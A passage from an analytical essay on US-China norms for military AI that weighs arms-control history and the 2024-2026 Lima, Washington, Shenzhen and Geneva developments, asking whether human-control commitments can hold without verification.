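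Xiao says that progress in official talks will probably need "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and she asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before they meet. So distrust can still stop the cooperation she proposes. Most of her agenda also concerns criminals, terrorists and failures of frontier models, which are easier subjects than the AI-enabled weapons that her colleague Fu wrote about in 2020.

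### When norms have lasted

Lamberth and Scharre offer a different kind of support for the Noema proposal, based on the history of arms control. They argue that states are more willing to give up a weapon if it has little military value and seems especially horrible. Military value usually matters more. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than poison gas, yet the nuclear powers keep them because no other weapon serves the same purpose.

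Even states that are willing to follow a rule need one they can keep. Clear rules are easier to keep, and complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has worked so far, partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. States must also be able to avoid breaking a rule by accident. Germany and Britain at first held back from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, until German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin in return.

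Two rivals can agree more easily than fifty states can, which is a reason to start with the United States and China, although AI is spreading to many other armed forces.

Lamberth and Scharre give verification more weight than the defenders' reply suggests. Their longer study, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), says that agreements can succeed without formal verification and lists several that had none, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on using poison gas. But it also says states must be able to observe, by some means, whether a competitor is complying. The later article calls this ability "essential" for long-term success.

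Their reason is reciprocity. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". A state that holds back because it fears retaliation must expect its rival to notice a violation.

A norm against attacking nuclear power stations does well by these standards because the line is clear, the possible harm is appalling, and the whole world would know about a violation. A norm requiring "appropriate" human oversight is much harder to sustain, since the word is vague, removing the operator may be valuable in a fast battle, and a rival would probably never find out.

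### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the critics' best historical example. It opened for signature in April 1972, about six weeks before the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that Britain's draft provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision when they negotiated the final text.

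The United States and the Soviet Union signed both the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the Biological Weapons Convention in the spring of 1972. Moscow then violated the convention on an enormous scale. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it was greatly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time, and the work continued under Russia into at least the 1990s. No other country has had a programme as large or as sophisticated. The naval agreement covered ships in plain view of each other, while the convention covered work that a state could hide in a laboratory. A rule about human oversight of weapons looks much more like the convention.

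The case gives critics less support for the claim that the honest side suffered for complying. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention, so the United States did not disarm because it believed a Soviet promise. Still, the American adoption of the norm did not stop the Soviet programme.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) calls it essentially "a gentleman’s agreement with diplomatic trappings". Talks on verification have made little progress since the United States rejected a proposal in 2001.

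Arms control agreements without inspectors are common. Wan and colleagues at Uppsala University examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and sorted them into four groups: those with independent verification, those in which states report on themselves, those that provide only for consultation, and those with no oversight. The last group was the largest, at nearly 40 per cent.

That figure does not measure how many of the agreements worked. The researchers call the lack of oversight a political choice, "and a fragile one", because nothing slows the collapse of a treaty without oversight when trust declines. This is plausible, but their counts do not show whether agreements with inspectors lasted longer than those without. The INF Treaty and New START have both ended, although both had inspectors.

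Wan and colleagues are more hopeful about the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which they say has damaged the reputations of states that use them. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons openly. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might do some good elsewhere but leave out the two countries Fu and Allen were writing about.

### If only one side keeps the rule

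Critics can reply that an unchecked norm may restrain only the side that takes it seriously. Horowitz and Scharre accept that this could happen, since a country that stopped developing some military use of AI because it believed its rivals were following a code of conduct would be exposed if those rivals cheated. They think democracies may face a greater risk because their bureaucracies often have strict procedures for complying with agreements, so they suggest that an informal code might be better than one that leads countries to give up capabilities.

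Defenders answer that some restraint serves a state's own interest, whatever its rival does. Commanders don't want a weapon that mistakes a school for a barracks or fires on a friendly ship. A military that tests its weapons thoroughly gets better weapons, even if the other side's testing is a sham.

Control of nuclear weapons is probably the best example. A government that insists on a human decision before any launch does so largely because it fears a catastrophic error by its own machines. If it learned that a rival had automated its launches, it would be alarmed, but it would hardly want to automate its own. Horowitz and Scharre therefore argue that such a state can adopt its own limit without first verifying the other's behaviour, and that it would lose relatively little if the other cheated.

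Even here, interests can differ. A government that fears a first strike could kill its leaders may want a system that would retaliate automatically, and the Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic one. Such a government might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. It is also unclear what an agreement adds if each side would have behaved the same way without it. Horowitz and Scharre say that public statements can help officials arguing for caution inside their own governments, and can encourage other states to follow if those states find them credible.

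The answer is much weaker for weapons that have to react quickly. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 what America would do if its competitors' machines could decide faster, "even if they’re bad". A navy might prefer to keep a person in charge of its missile defences but still automate them once it suspected that the other fleet had done so. Its restraint depends on what it believes about its rival, and a norm gives it no way to check whether that belief is true.

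## What Washington and Beijing have agreed since, and what can be checked

Fu and Allen called for official talks and common norms, and since 2024 Washington and Beijing have produced a little of both. Two of their promises concern human control over military force. Both are declaratory commitments, meaning public promises with no agreed way to check them. The other steps set up talks or emergency channels, which commit each side to less.

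### The dialogue after 2020

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua continued after the essays and had reached 14 rounds by mid-2026. The two teams also compiled parallel glossaries of AI terms. This was useful because a rule on "autonomous" weapons achieves little if one government applies the word to any drone that picks its own targets and the other applies it only to a machine that nobody can switch off.

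Participants mostly describe the dialogue's benefit as better understanding. It is unclear whether it also contributed to the two governments' 2026 agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. CISS recorded general agreement on a crisis-management mechanism for AI in October 2020, but the governments could have taken the idea from elsewhere. Hotlines are an old idea in arms control, and Horowitz and Scharre suggested one for autonomous weapons in 2021. The official Chinese list of what the governments agreed in 2026 does not mention the dialogue. Any influence would also be hard to trace because the talks are deniable, and an official who took an idea from them would have little reason to admit it.

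### Geneva and Lima in 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and the two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said afterwards that the Americans had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and made no commitments. Ryan Hass, a Brookings scholar who had advised President Obama on China, later called the talks "shambolic".

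The two presidents made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this affirmation in very similar words. They also said they should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", but that phrase is too vague to rule out any particular action.

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is clear but narrow, because it covers only the decision to use them. The United States had already gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. If an AI system mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles, a president could order a launch based on that false warning, and this would still be consistent with the Lima wording because a human made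 the decision.

Neither government offered the other a way to check its commitment, and neither could inspect the other's launch procedures. The statement probably required little of either, because neither was known to want a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. Still, Beijing had not said this jointly with Washington before. In May 2024, a State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments to human control. China partly did so six months later in the joint statement, which Russia did not join.

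### The Washington summit and the incident channel

Official talks on AI came back under President Donald Trump. He and Xi agreed to open them in Beijing in May 2026, and the details followed when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own account of the AI agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages, which differ in small ways:

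| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency contact | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese account uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably doesn't matter here because everyone knows what Trump means. It would matter in an agreement on weapons, where someone could argue that a simple targeting program is AI but not "super intelligence".

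Both governments say they will create the channel, but have not said how it will work. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would warrant a call or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* added that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

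Without a threshold, neither side can easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement. If an American AI model went wrong and Washington kept quiet, Washington could later say that the incident had not been serious enough to report. Beijing might never learn of it. The naval agreement of 1972 avoided this problem because its violations were visible.

The channel also seems to be mainly about AI models rather than weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on it during the talks before the summit, which also covered trade. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's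 lead.

In a separate promise, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), also attributed the memorandum to the Chinese foreign ministry and described the ministry's one-page statement as light on details.

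The memorandum could do more than the AI channel to help manage incidents involving AI-enabled weapons, although Xinhua's description of it does not mention AI. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship because of a software fault, the two navies would need to talk within minutes. The September announcements leave open whether they would use the military arrangements, the AI channel or both.

It is uncertain whether the dialogue round due in November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither Xinhua's report of their meeting nor Bessent's remarks the next day mention a separate session or a signed military memorandum.

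### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the meeting had produced an agreement on military AI, which he listed among the main achievements of Trump's trip. Reuters reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, published by AsiaOne (2026).

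Bessent described the agreement in three ways. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These would be very different rules. Applied to four cases, they come out roughly like this:

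| Case | A human in "any military decisions" | No autonomy in "major military actions" | A human involved when a "major military operation" is launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system fires a nuclear missile by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A general orders an offensive in which drones choose their own targets | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
| A single patrol drone destroys a truck without asking anyone | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
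| A ship's defences automatically shoot down a missile | Forbidden, unless switching them on counts as involvement | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

The second case matters most. Under the first version, a person would have to help choose every target. Under the third, a general could approve an offensive and then leave the killing to machines. All three versions rule out an AI that starts a war by itself, which few governments would want.

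Bessent's word "involved" also sets a weaker requirement than human oversight. An officer who approves a hundred AI recommendations an hour is involved in each decision but has too little time to judge the targets.

The narrower versions are more plausible because they fit existing policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Warships have also had defences with an automatic mode for decades. A rule covering every military decision would force the United States to change its policy and some of its equipment, and Bessent announced no such change.

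China could accept a narrow rule just as easily. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, and a drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off would not fit the description.

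The Chinese account of the meeting is much less specific than Bessent's. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's own call rather than an agreement between the two presidents, and does not mention military decisions.

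Trump's own account is even vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi thought at least some minimum guardrails would be good, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

The evidence for a shared rule is weaker than it was after Lima, when both governments published the central sentence. Xi may well have agreed to everything Bessent described, since governments often omit things from their accounts of meetings. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua defines a military decision or describes a way to check compliance. If China later deployed drones that chose their own targets, Washington could not quote Xinhua's report to show that Beijing had broken a commitment.

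The presidents had another chance to put something in writing that day, when they met Russian President Vladimir Putin and issued a joint declaration. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) summarizes its contents as UN reform, fuel supplies, limits on international courts and a statement that nuclear war is bad, and does not mention human control of weapons. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

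### The treaty talks that failed in Geneva

While Bessent was describing the Shenzhen agreement on television, diplomats in Geneva were in the last hours of a week-long conference on whether to take the more ambitious step of negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. They represented the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states banned blinding lasers in 1995. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate.

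The UN talks in Geneva broke down just before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that an overwhelming majority wanted a mandate for a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led a push to negotiate one within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so the conference settled for asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding.

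Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough and that states do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The United States has also defended the existing law, and Bot Mutiny reported before the conference that both countries were trying to block binding rules. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover very little.

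It is unclear whether any of the three raised verification in Geneva, but their usual arguments do not depend on it. A government that thinks existing law is sufficient would oppose a new treaty even if perfect inspections were possible. The outcome is therefore better evidence about the consensus rule, and about what the largest military powers want to keep, than about whether anyone could check compliance.

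The Geneva conference supports Fu's doubts about a global ban. It also weakens the idea that an understanding between Washington and Beijing will soon spread to everyone else, because other states had more ambitious plans than the United States and Russia would accept.

### Two ways to read the record

On a favourable reading, the record since 2024 shows norms developing without inspectors. In Lima the two presidents spoke of human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle survived a change of American president and a trade war, and two years later, by Bessent's account, the two countries extended it to military AI more generally. The two governments now have plans for regular AI talks, an incident channel and a military memorandum, none of which existed when Fu and Allen wrote. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the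 Associated Press in September that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability in the relationship "more durable and institutionalized".

A sceptic would say the two governments made these promises because they required so little. Neither has publicly given up a weapon or changed a military doctrine as a result. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the military agreement, and that American AI labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He meant to reassure, but his comment also suggests that the agreement requires very little, because a rule that limited how well either side could fight would affect the competition.

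The sceptical reading fits the Shenzhen understanding better. The two governments have been clearest about the decision to use nuclear weapons, where neither seems to want automation. Their public accounts are vague or differ from each other on ordinary combat, where giving up autonomy could mean losing a battle. Governments would behave this way if they stated norms only where they already intended to follow them.

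The Lima statement still has some value, because a future Chinese or American general who proposed automating a nuclear launch would have to explain why his government should go back on its president's word. The incident channel could also be valuable, even if both governments agreed to it mainly because it required little of them, since one honest call during a false alarm might prevent a war.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A signed military memorandum would be real progress, especially if it included procedures for handling accidents with uncrewed ships and aircraft. A sentence on military AI that both governments published in the same words, as they did in Lima, would also be real progress.
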